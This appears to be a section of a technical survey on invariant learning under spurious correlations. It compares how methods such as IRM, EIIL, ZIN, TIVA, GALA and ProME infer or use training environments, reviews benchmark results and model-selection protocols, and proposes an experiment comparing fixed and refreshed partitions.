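EIIL is slightly better than IRM on one dataset and far worse than guessing on the other. The training accuracies help explain why. Each method without environment labels has nearly the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected if it learned much the same predictor twice. EIIL's is close to 75% both times, which is the accuracy it would get by predicting from shape. Only IRM behaves differently on the two datasets, because only the data it receives differ between them.

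ERM does well on MCOLOR and fails on coloured MNIST because colour is the better predictor in the pooled data of both. A method can therefore score well on a benchmark where the stronger feature is always spurious just by avoiding whatever features ERM learns.

### Assuming that one feature is always stronger

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for graphs, such as molecules. In the simplest case, each graph consists of an invariant piece and a spurious piece. Suppose the invariant piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious piece disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. If we pool equal amounts of data from the two environments, each piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time, and we could swap their roles without changing the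 pooled data.

They propose two assumptions to make the problem solvable. "Variation sufficiency" requires every spurious piece to change its relation to the label between some pair of training environments. "Variation consistency" requires the piece with the stronger relation to the label to be the same in every environment, which excludes the case above.

The second assumption does not by itself resolve the example in *ZIN*, although they say it does. Colour is more reliable than shape in all four environments of that example, and the spurious feature varies in each process, so both processes satisfy both assumptions and still produce the same pooled data. Their method, GALA, separates the graphs that an assistant model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and the theorem behind it also assumes that the spurious pieces in these two groups have nothing in common once we know the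 label.

In experiments on graphs with three classes, GALA reached 72.5% test accuracy when the invariant piece was 70% reliable and the spurious one 90%, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 39.7% for EIIL. When the reliabilities were 80% and 70%, it reached 83.7%, compared with 75.7% for ERM. So GALA can work whichever piece is more reliable. However, the impossibility result concerns pairs of datasets that differ only in having the two reliabilities swapped, and the four datasets in this test include no such pair.

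### Letting side information choose the partition

The method in *ZIN*, which has the same name as the paper, bases its partition on side information z, such as time or place. A small network ρ reads z and gives each example a probability of belonging to each of K environments. ZIN then solves

min over Φ and w, max over ρ and w₁, …, w_K, of R(w, Φ) + λ Σₖ [ Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ) ],

where R is the average loss over all the data, and Rₖ is the same average with each example's loss multiplied by its probability of belonging to environment k. The classifier w is shared, while wₖ serves environment k alone. Each bracket measures how much environment k would gain from having its own classifier. Features that satisfy the invariance condition leave nothing to gain, whereas for spurious features ρ looks for the grouping that makes the gain as large as possible.

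Suppose we know the year in which each coloured MNIST image was collected, and colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in even years and 90% in odd years. The table gives the loss and the penalty before multiplication by λ. The last column shows the results if ρ instead receives each example's index in the dataset.

| Features used | Loss | Penalty, ρ sees the year | Penalty, ρ sees the index |
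|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.423 | 0.010 | 0.423 |
| Shape | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.009 | 0.354 |

When ρ uses the year, the method selects shape once λ exceeds about 24. The index instead lets ρ produce any partition, including one that puts all the examples with label 1 in one environment and the rest in the other. Each environment's own classifier then has zero loss, so the penalty equals the ordinary loss, and the method selects both features, as ERM does.

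In practice, ZIN first trains the model on the ordinary loss while ρ learns to maximise an IRMv1-style penalty. It then freezes ρ and trains the model for invariance, so its final partition is static in this report's terminology, although the formula implies a more dynamic one.

### When side information is good enough

Let H(Y | A) be the lowest loss that any predictor using A can reach. ZIN identifies the invariant features X_v under two conditions.

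1. **The partition preserves invariance.** For every possible ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(z)) = H(Y | X_v). Once we know the invariant features, no grouping based on z helps predict the label.
2. **The partition exposes spurious features.** For each spurious feature X_s, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(z)) smaller than H(Y | X_s) by at least a fixed positive amount.

In the proof for feature selection, condition 2 implies that any set containing a spurious feature is penalized, and a large enough λ makes this penalty outweigh any reduction in loss. Condition 1 implies that the invariant features are not penalized, and dropping any of them raises the loss. Both conditions are necessary, and condition 1 fails if ρ can depend on the label, on the input and label together, or on the example's index.

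The proof assumes that every feature carries some information that the others lack, and that adding a second feature does not reduce a spurious feature's penalty to zero. In the table, adding shape reduces colour's penalty only from 0.010 to 0.009. But if the invariant feature predicted the label perfectly, adding it would reduce the penalty to zero, and the method could not reject colour. The guarantee covers selecting among given features and, under stricter conditions, linear combinations of them, but not deep networks that learn their own features.

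An ablation tested a case where the conditions fail, using synthetic data with map coordinates. The spurious relation changed only along the second coordinate. The worst test accuracy was 16.6% for ERM and 58.7% for EIIL.

| What ρ receives | Condition that fails | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | None | 77.2% |
| First coordinate | Exposes spurious features | 16.8% |
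| Input | Preserves invariance | 26.0% |
| Input and label | Preserves invariance | 58.9% |

With an uninformative coordinate ZIN does no better than ERM, and with the input and label it does about as well as EIIL.

In similar tests with time as the side information, ZIN came within a percentage point of IRM with the true environments. In one setting, the spurious feature predicted the label correctly 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second, while the invariant feature did so 90% of the time throughout. The worst test accuracy was 85.4% for ZIN, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. The invariant feature is the better predictor on average here, so EIIL's reference model had presumably learned it. When the invariant feature was correct 80% of the time, EIIL did better than ERM (49.2% against 25.8%) but worse than ZIN (75.4%).

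The results on real data are similar, with some complications. In house-price prediction, ZIN used the year of construction as side information and had an average squared error of 0.334 at test, compared with 0.476 for ERM, 0.462 for HRM and 0.963 for EIIL. Adding the year as an extra input did not help EIIL. It lowered HRM's average error to 0.422 but slightly raised its worst-case error.

In classifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN was 66.1% accurate on an unseen continent when it used location and 62.5% when it used climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. Climate helps determine what grows in a place, so it gives direct information about the label and violates condition 1.

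The last task was to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature. ZIN's worst test accuracy rose from 47.6% with one annotation as side information to 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations is "high cheekbones", which a smile may produce. If so, it breaks condition 1, yet accuracy improved. This suggests that a mild violation can be tolerable, and that it is hard to be sure the condition holds.

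### Looking for side information inside the input

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, try to find side information automatically. They assume that part of the input is independent of the label but can expose every spurious feature when used to split the data into environments. Suppose half the coloured MNIST images of each label have a scanner mark in the margin, and colour agrees with the label in 90% of marked images and 80% of unmarked ones. The mark alone doesn't help predict the label, but splitting the images by it gives two environments that expose colour as spurious.

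Tan and colleagues' method, TIVA, replaces z with u(x), a function of the input that must have zero mutual information with the label. We can measure independence from the label without knowing the invariant features, whereas ZIN's condition 1 refers to those features. To derive condition 1 from this independence, they assume "faithfulness", meaning that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, never because two effects happen to cancel. Under this assumption, a variable that is independent of the label can't be an effect of it, so it tells us nothing more about the label once we know the label's direct causes.

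Faithfulness is a substantial assumption, and ordinary coloured MNIST violates it. Suppose u(x) records whether shape and colour indicate the same label. They do so 67.5% of the time for either label, so u(x) is independent of the label. However, shape indicates the correct label for 94% of the images where the two features match and 35% of those where they don't, so a partition based on u(x) penalises shape. A version of TIVA that learns u freely could choose this function, but the version that only selects columns of a table could not, because shape and colour each carry information about the label.

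TIVA did better than ZIN on house prices (error of 0.305 against 0.334) and land cover (68.3% against 66.1%). On the smile task, the version that learns u had a worst test accuracy of 60.3%, while the version that selects features had 45.7%, which was below ERM. On the hardest synthetic test with time, TIVA reached 34.8%, compared with 64.7% for ZIN and 59.4% for EIIL.

It isn't enough for a variable to be independent of the label, since random noise is too. When Tan and colleagues replaced the time variable with noise, TIVA performed about as badly as ERM. TIVA needs something in the input that exposes the spurious features.

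### Hidden environments in recommendation

In a more recent result, the extra assumption is about the form of the model. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that recommend items to users whose preferences shift with a hidden environment, such as weekdays versus weekends. Its method, CILER, aims to separate each user's stable preferences from the environment-sensitive ones. Unlike an invariant learner, CILER also uses the sensitive preferences to make predictions.

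They first show that records of users' choices can't separate stable preferences from sensitive ones. Let s be a stable preference and v a sensitive one. We could replace s with s + v and have the rest of the model subtract v. The predictions would stay the same, but the component labelled "stable" would now change with the environment. As in the shape and colour example, no amount of such data would reveal the difference.

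CILER requires the hidden environment to follow a distribution from a chosen family, with parameters that depend on known facts about the user. It also requires the sensitive preferences to depend on one another through polynomials whose coefficients vary with those facts. Under further conditions, any two such models that fit the data equally well agree on the sensitive preferences, except for their order and the scale of each.

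These conditions are demanding. The family, the polynomial degree and the causal order of the preferences must all be correct, and the model's internal scores must be recoverable from users' choices. The known facts must also vary enough. With k hidden dimensions and m parameters for each, the theorem needs mk + 1 user profiles that shift the parameters in independent directions, so four dimensions with two parameters each would require nine profiles. The impossibility theorem does not apply to this result because its assumptions rule out most of the alternative explanations in advance.

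CILER ranked first on all twelve measures of recommendation quality under shift, across three datasets and against thirteen other methods. Its gains over the best competitor ranged from 2.7% to 25.6%. Removing either restriction made every measure worse. On the synthetic dataset, however, removing a component that has no role in the theorem hurt performance more than removing either restriction. Better recommendations are therefore not good evidence that the model has identified the true preferences.

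### Checking the assumptions

The impossibility result applies to checks as well as training methods. Any statistic computed from pooled inputs and labels has the same value whether shape or colour is invariant. A useful check therefore needs additional information, such as labelled data from the expected shift, results from an experiment that changes one feature, or knowledge of how the data arose.

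Diagnostics for environments can mislead when the environments are inferred. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest checking that environments differ enough by measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across them, then taking the median over features. When they made the environments in coloured MNIST more diverse, this median rose from 0.12 to 0.45 and IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84%. But the measure can't distinguish a successful inferred partition from a failed one. If shape and colour are the only features, the median is exactly 1 whether we split the data by whether colour agrees with the label or by whether shape does.

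*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead checks whether individual input features carry at least 0.05 nats of information about the environment. The split by colour agreement would fail this check because neither shape nor colour alone reveals an image's environment, yet IRM can use that split to remove colour.

Even with correct environment labels, testing for invariance is difficult. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that if the environments shift enough of the causes and effects of the label, the invariant sets of variables are exactly those that contain all its direct causes and none of its effects. The direct causes alone are the smallest such set. But at a nominal error rate of 5%, two natural tests rejected invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time. The best test Patel found still rejected them too often.

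The checks in the table can reveal some failures, but none of them proves that the assumption holds.

| Family of methods | Assumption it relies on | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| IRM and REx with supplied environments | Every spurious relation varies between environments and the invariant one does not | Compare each known feature's relation to the label across environments, and test on an environment left out of training |
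| EIIL, JTT, FEED and XRM | The reference model relies on the spurious feature | See whether its accuracy drops sharply on labelled data from the expected shift |
| Clusters of features | Clusters follow the spurious attribute, and its relation to the label varies between the final environments | Label a small sample by attribute and compare it with the clusters |
| Decorr | Breaking correlations between features helps a model that is too simple or has too little data | Compare with random partitions on shifted data |
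| HRM, KerHRM and EDNIL | Early rounds mostly separate invariant from spurious features | Repeat from different starting points, then test the features that survive on shifted data |
| CaaM | The confounder branch holds context and not the object | Change the background and the object separately and see which branch responds |
| GALA | One piece is always the stronger predictor, and the assistant's errors separate the spurious pieces | Use expert knowledge of the pieces, or edit one piece at a time |
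| ZIN | Side information adds nothing about the label once the invariant features are known, but exposes every spurious feature | Draw the causal graph, and reject side information that directly causes the label or results from it |
| TIVA | Part of the input is independent of the label and exposes every spurious feature, and faithfulness holds | Estimate its mutual information with the label; faithfulness needs causal knowledge |
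| CILER | The model's form is correct, and known facts about users vary enough | Fit simulated data with known preferences, and vary the assumed family and polynomial degree |

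## Measured differences between fixed and updated partitions

Several methods scored higher when they updated their partitions, but most of these experiments also changed something else. For example, CaaM's fixed partitions of NICO came from human labels, while its updated ones came from its own search. ProME (Wang et al., 2026) allows a fairer comparison because its fixed and refreshed versions minimise the same objective and differ only in how often they recompute the partition.

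### How ProME makes and uses its partition

On Waterbirds, ProME starts with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trains it for five epochs on the ordinary loss. It then splits the training images at the median of their prototype margins, which measure how much closer an image's features are to its own class's average than to the other's. If the network has learned the background, a waterbird on land tends to have a low margin because its features resemble a landbird's. For another 3,000 steps, the network minimises

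average loss + λ · (IRMv1 penalty + variance of the losses across environments),

with λ rising from 1 to 3.

The variance term is the one V-REx uses. With two environments, the higher loss equals the average plus the square root of the variance. Losses of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, have an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, so the higher loss is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Wang and colleagues extend this to a guarantee for the true groups, but it is strong only if each group has nearly the same distribution as one of the environments. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up at most 2.3% of either half, so the guaranteed worst-group accuracy is at most about 2%.

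The median split also produces a weaker contrast between training environments than the reported figures suggest. Wang and colleagues report that images with mismatched backgrounds make up 68% of the low-margin environment and 1% of the high-margin one. These shares come from a plot of test images, where mismatches are much more common, so they can't describe the training partition. Only about 5% of the training images have a mismatched background, so even a perfect median split would give one half with 10% and another with none. EIIL's search, by contrast, can put most of the mismatches in a small environment of their own.

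EIIL gets much of its benefit from giving more weight to the images in its small environment. ProME splits the data into equal halves, which gives every image the same weight. At λ = 0 its objective is therefore the ERM loss, and any benefit from the partition has to come from the penalties.

### Frozen, live and refreshed partitions

An algorithm of this kind can get its partition in three ways:

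- **From a frozen reference model.** A separate network supplies the margins, as in EIIL, and the partition never changes.
- **Once from the network in training.** The network's own margins after the five ordinary epochs determine the split, which then stays fixed. This is standard ProME.
- **Repeatedly from the network in training.** ProME-Refresh recomputes the split every 50 or 100 steps.

Only ProME-Refresh updates its partition. Standard ProME keeps its partition fixed, even though it derives that partition from the network the partition later helps train.

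Wang and colleagues compared sources on Waterbirds, running each variant three times. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after refitting the last layer on group-balanced validation images.

| Source of the partition | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, split by margin | 68.95 ± 3.39% | 90.60 ± 0.95% |
| Network in training, split by margin | 78.85 ± 3.56% | 90.34 ± 1.75% |
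| Network in training, split by loss | 81.15 ± 1.11% | 91.59 ± 1.21% |
| Network in training, split by margin, no penalty | 72.95 ± 1.02% | 90.71 ± 1.66% |

Before refitting, taking the split from the network in training raised worst-group accuracy by 9.9 points. The standard error is roughly 3 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The split from a frozen model did worse than no penalty. One possible reason is that images that are hard for one network may be easy for another, in which case the penalty would act on the wrong examples.

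The margin doesn't seem essential. Splitting by the network's loss, which is closer to what EIIL does, scored slightly higher in both columns. In another comparison on Waterbirds, splitting by margin scored 90.3% and splitting by loss scored 86.8%, but the prototypes in that test used background labels for the training images.

After refitting, the 9.9-point gain is gone. The variant with a frozen source is 0.3 points ahead, and the variant without a penalty does as well as the others.

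### Features and the final classifier

A network's worst-group accuracy depends on its features and on how its final classifier weighs them. Suppose the features include one number for the bird and one for the background, each +1 or −1. A classifier that adds the bird number to twice the background number will misclassify every bird on the wrong background. Doubling the bird number instead will classify them all correctly. Refitting the classifier can make this change, but it can't recover information about the bird that the features lack.

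The ProME results therefore suggest that all four variants learned about equally useful features, and that the partition and the penalty mainly affected how the network used them. ProME also discards a small layer between the main network and the original classifier before refitting, so some of the difference between variants may have been in that layer. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on CivilComments, where refitting reduced the spread between variants from 10.0 points to 0.3. With three runs per variant, however, the Waterbirds comparison could easily miss a one- or two-point difference in feature quality.

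Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced this form of last-layer refitting, arguing that ERM already learns the useful features well enough. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested the idea more broadly by balancing the data used to train either the features or the classifier. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points over ERM, while balancing for the features lowered it by 0.3. Where some attributes were rare, balancing for the features added 1.1 points and balancing for the classifier added nothing.

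The benefit of refitting seems to come from the balance of the data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the held-out data used for refitting. Refitting tended to beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced. The refitted classifier's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained by ERM at the same ratio.

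Accuracy also depends on whether the network was trained on the refitting data. When Wang and colleagues refitted ProME's classifier on group-balanced training images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8%, compared with 92.5% for validation images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. The smallest training group has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. A network can memorise 56 images, which makes their features a poor predictor of how it will represent new ones.

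Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined refitting on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Refitting also needs group labels for at least a small dataset. Someone without them would have to use the network as it was before refitting, so the 9.9 points would matter to them.

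### No direct test of refreshing

Wang and colleagues do not report a direct accuracy comparison between standard ProME and ProME-Refresh. Their comparison of sources varies which network supplies the split, not how often the split changes. They also do not specify which version of ProME its variants used.

One sweep on Waterbirds varied the refresh period and included a setting with no refreshes. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 92.1% and 93.1% across that sweep and two others, which varied λ and a scaling factor in the classifier. This is weak evidence that refreshing makes no difference, for three reasons. The variant in these sweeps used background labels for the training images to balance its prototypes, so it had information that ProME normally lacks. Both versions of ProME refresh their prototypes, but only ProME-Refresh also updates the partition, so the sweep may not have changed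 the partition schedule. Judging by how high they are, the scores also appear to have been measured after refitting, when even removing the penalty made no measurable difference.

### Published scores by access to group labels

Methods for inferring groups often use some group labels, and their scores depend heavily on how many they use. The table gives published worst-group accuracies. The scores for last-layer refitting and ProME come from a comparison by Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from one by Pezeshki and colleagues, who developed XRM.

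| Use of group labels | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.2% |
| None | EIIL | 64.5% | 41.7% | – |
| None | JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| None | XRM with GroupDRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Validation set, to choose settings | EIIL | 78.7% | 77.8% | 67.0% |
| Validation set, to choose settings | JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.3% |
| Validation set, to choose settings and fit the classifier | Last-layer refitting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
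| Validation set, to choose settings and fit the classifier | ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Training and validation sets | GroupDRO | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.8% |

Without validation labels, EIIL loses 36 points on CelebA and JTT loses 33, which puts both below ERM. XRM, which has its own rule for choosing settings, does about as well as GroupDRO with human labels. ProME scores highest on all three datasets, but on Waterbirds it beats last-layer refitting alone by only 0.2 points.

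These comparisons are rough because the protocols differ. Published ERM scores on Waterbirds range from 60.0% (Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) to the 74.9% that Wang and colleagues list, and this 14.9-point difference is larger than many of the gains in the table. For EIIL on CelebA with validation labels, Pezeshki and colleagues give 77.8% and Wang and colleagues give 83.3%.

ProME's 8.6-point lead over refitting on CivilComments also needs care, because the two scores don't measure the same thing. Hill and colleagues explain that one version of this dataset merges all mentions of demographic identities into a single attribute, while another keeps them separate. They say the work that introduced refitting used the merged version, whereas ProME's score covers 16 groups based on separate identities. Finer groups usually lower the worst score, so this difference probably doesn't favour ProME.

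GroupDRO averaged 78.1% over seven datasets with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human-annotated groups, but the whole difference comes from coloured MNIST, where the scores were 69.7% and 10.1%. On the other six datasets, the averages are 79.5% and 80.1%. XRM's groups don't suit every training method. On CivilComments, a method that discards data until all groups are the same size scored 44.6% with XRM's groups and 65.4% with the class labels alone.

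### How model selection decides the result

Training produces many candidate models, with different settings and stopping points, and researchers must choose one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much this choice matters. They compared ERM with eight other algorithms on seven image datasets, using the same networks and the same number of settings for each algorithm. For every dataset, each environment served as the test environment in turn. They chose models by three rules:

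- accuracy on held-out data from the training environments,
- accuracy on a training environment left out of training,
- accuracy on data from the test environment itself, which would not normally be available.

| Selection rule | Coloured MNIST, ERM | Coloured MNIST, IRM | Seven datasets, ERM | Seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Environment left out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
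| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The coloured MNIST scores are averages over three test environments. In two of the three cases, the environment with reversed colours is used for training, so colour is a poor predictor in the pooled data and ERM learns shape. If ERM scores 73% in those two cases and 10% in the third, its average is 52%, which is what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured.

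IRM clearly beat ERM only when the test environment was used to choose the model. Choosing by accuracy on the training environments selects the wrong model, because colour is the better predictor there in the standard arrangement. Even if IRM learns shape in some runs, a run that learned colour will score higher and be chosen. Holding out one of the two training environments for this choice leaves only one to train on, so IRM has nothing to compare.

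IRM's small lead in the last row also depends on coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM averages 69.0% under test-environment selection. No algorithm beat ERM's overall average by more than one point under any of the rules. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark paper, reports that the 2020 study traced earlier reported gains largely to inconsistent protocols.

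Model selection matters at least as much for updated partitions as for fixed ones, because they also require choosing how often to update and when to stop. In the loop that alternates between colour and shape, selecting by training accuracy would pick a colour round every time.

Yang and colleagues used six datasets to compare rules for selecting a model without group labels. Choosing the model with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that averaged 15.0 points below that of the best available model. Choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy reduced this gap to 1.8 points. This rule can work when the hardest group accounts for much of one class's errors, but it would fail on coloured MNIST, where colour is the better predictor within each class too.

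ProME's results on CelebA also depend on choosing among saved versions of the network. Refitting a single version gave 86.9%. Refitting several and keeping the one that did best on validation data gave 89.3%, or 89.9% when the versions were saved at random points in training. This gain of two to three points is larger than ProME's one-point lead over ordinary refitting on CelebA.

### Recent tests of invariant learning against ERM

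Newer comparisons still give mixed results, and the type of environment explains much of the disagreement. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success for IRM. It created shortcuts in three text-classification datasets, by inserting them or by selecting examples, and varied their strength between two training environments. Most of the shortcuts agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never at test.

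IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training set, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse. Both methods trained only a linear classifier on the frozen features of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, so IRM's entire gain came from using the same features differently. This fits the ProME results. But the environments were designed to expose a known shortcut, and an algorithm that infers its partition doesn't have environments designed this way. Grunenwald and colleagues also review earlier work on language, in which IRM helped little with naturally occurring environments, such as genres of text, and more with designed ones.

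Results on natural image environments are less favourable. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracies of 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM, with IRM lower in every style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in datasets like PACS, the environment changes how images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. If so, an invariance penalty has little to correct.

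Pezeshki and colleagues tested inferred environments on five datasets of this kind, using CORAL, a method that makes the averages and correlations of features similar across environments. On four of them, the average accuracy was 68.5% for ERM, 69.8% for CORAL with human-annotated environments and 69.5% for CORAL with environments inferred by XRM. On the fifth, DomainNet, CORAL's lead over ERM was much larger, but their ERM score was only 31.7%, compared with the 41.2% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had obtained, so a weak baseline may explain most of that lead.

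Larger pretrained models have raised accuracy more than any of these methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% average accuracy on PACS for an ordinary linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP model, which was trained on images and their captions. A smaller CLIP model reached 95.0%. Adding information about the environment helped some mid-sized models but made little difference to the largest. Any method can improve on the 98.6% result by at most 1.4 points, though this result does not test IRM.

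However, high scores on PACS may be weak evidence of robustness to new conditions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) questions whether such benchmarks are hard enough for CLIP, given evidence that CLIP's pretraining data already included the test domains. It also warns that forcing a model like CLIP to ignore differences between environments could make it lose useful knowledge.

Pretraining also appears to help with spurious features. In tests on CelebA, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) ranks a large CLIP model and ImageNet pretraining as the two best approaches. Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that larger and more varied pretraining datasets consistently raised worst-group accuracy. A partition method that works with a small network may therefore add less to a large one. None of these benchmarks tests whether updating the partition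 would help.

### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of updating the partition, an experiment would have to change only the update schedule. ProME is a convenient starting point because it already has fixed and updated versions. Every run would start from a network saved after the ordinary epochs and use the same splitting rule, penalty, number of steps and selection rule.

| Partition during invariant training | What a comparison would test |
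|---|---|
| Keep the first split | Baseline |
| Recompute every 100 steps and replace the old split | Whether refreshing helps |
| Recompute every 100 steps and keep all the splits | Whether old splits protect against returning spurious features |
| Replace at the same times with splits from another run | Whether the split must match the current network |
| Move the same number of images between environments at random | Whether change alone has an effect |

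The last two comparisons matter because an updated partition differs from a fixed one in accuracy and also adds randomness, which can sometimes improve a network by itself.

A comparison of fixed and updated partitions should include datasets other than Waterbirds, because one good split may be enough for its single spurious feature. UrbanCars has two spurious features, so it would show whether later splits separate examples by one that the first split left mixed. A pair such as coloured MNIST and MCOLOR would show whether an update schedule helps only when the easier feature is spurious. XRM with GroupDRO scored 71% on coloured MNIST, compared with 37% for ERM, but 57% on MCOLOR, compared with 85% for ERM.

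The experiment would need many more than three runs per schedule. Before refitting, ProME's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the 5% significance level would require about 50 runs per schedule. After refitting, the standard deviation was 1.75 points, and about 12 runs would be enough. Researchers should report both scores, because refitting could hide a real improvement in the original classifier, and only the score before refitting applies to users who have no group labels.
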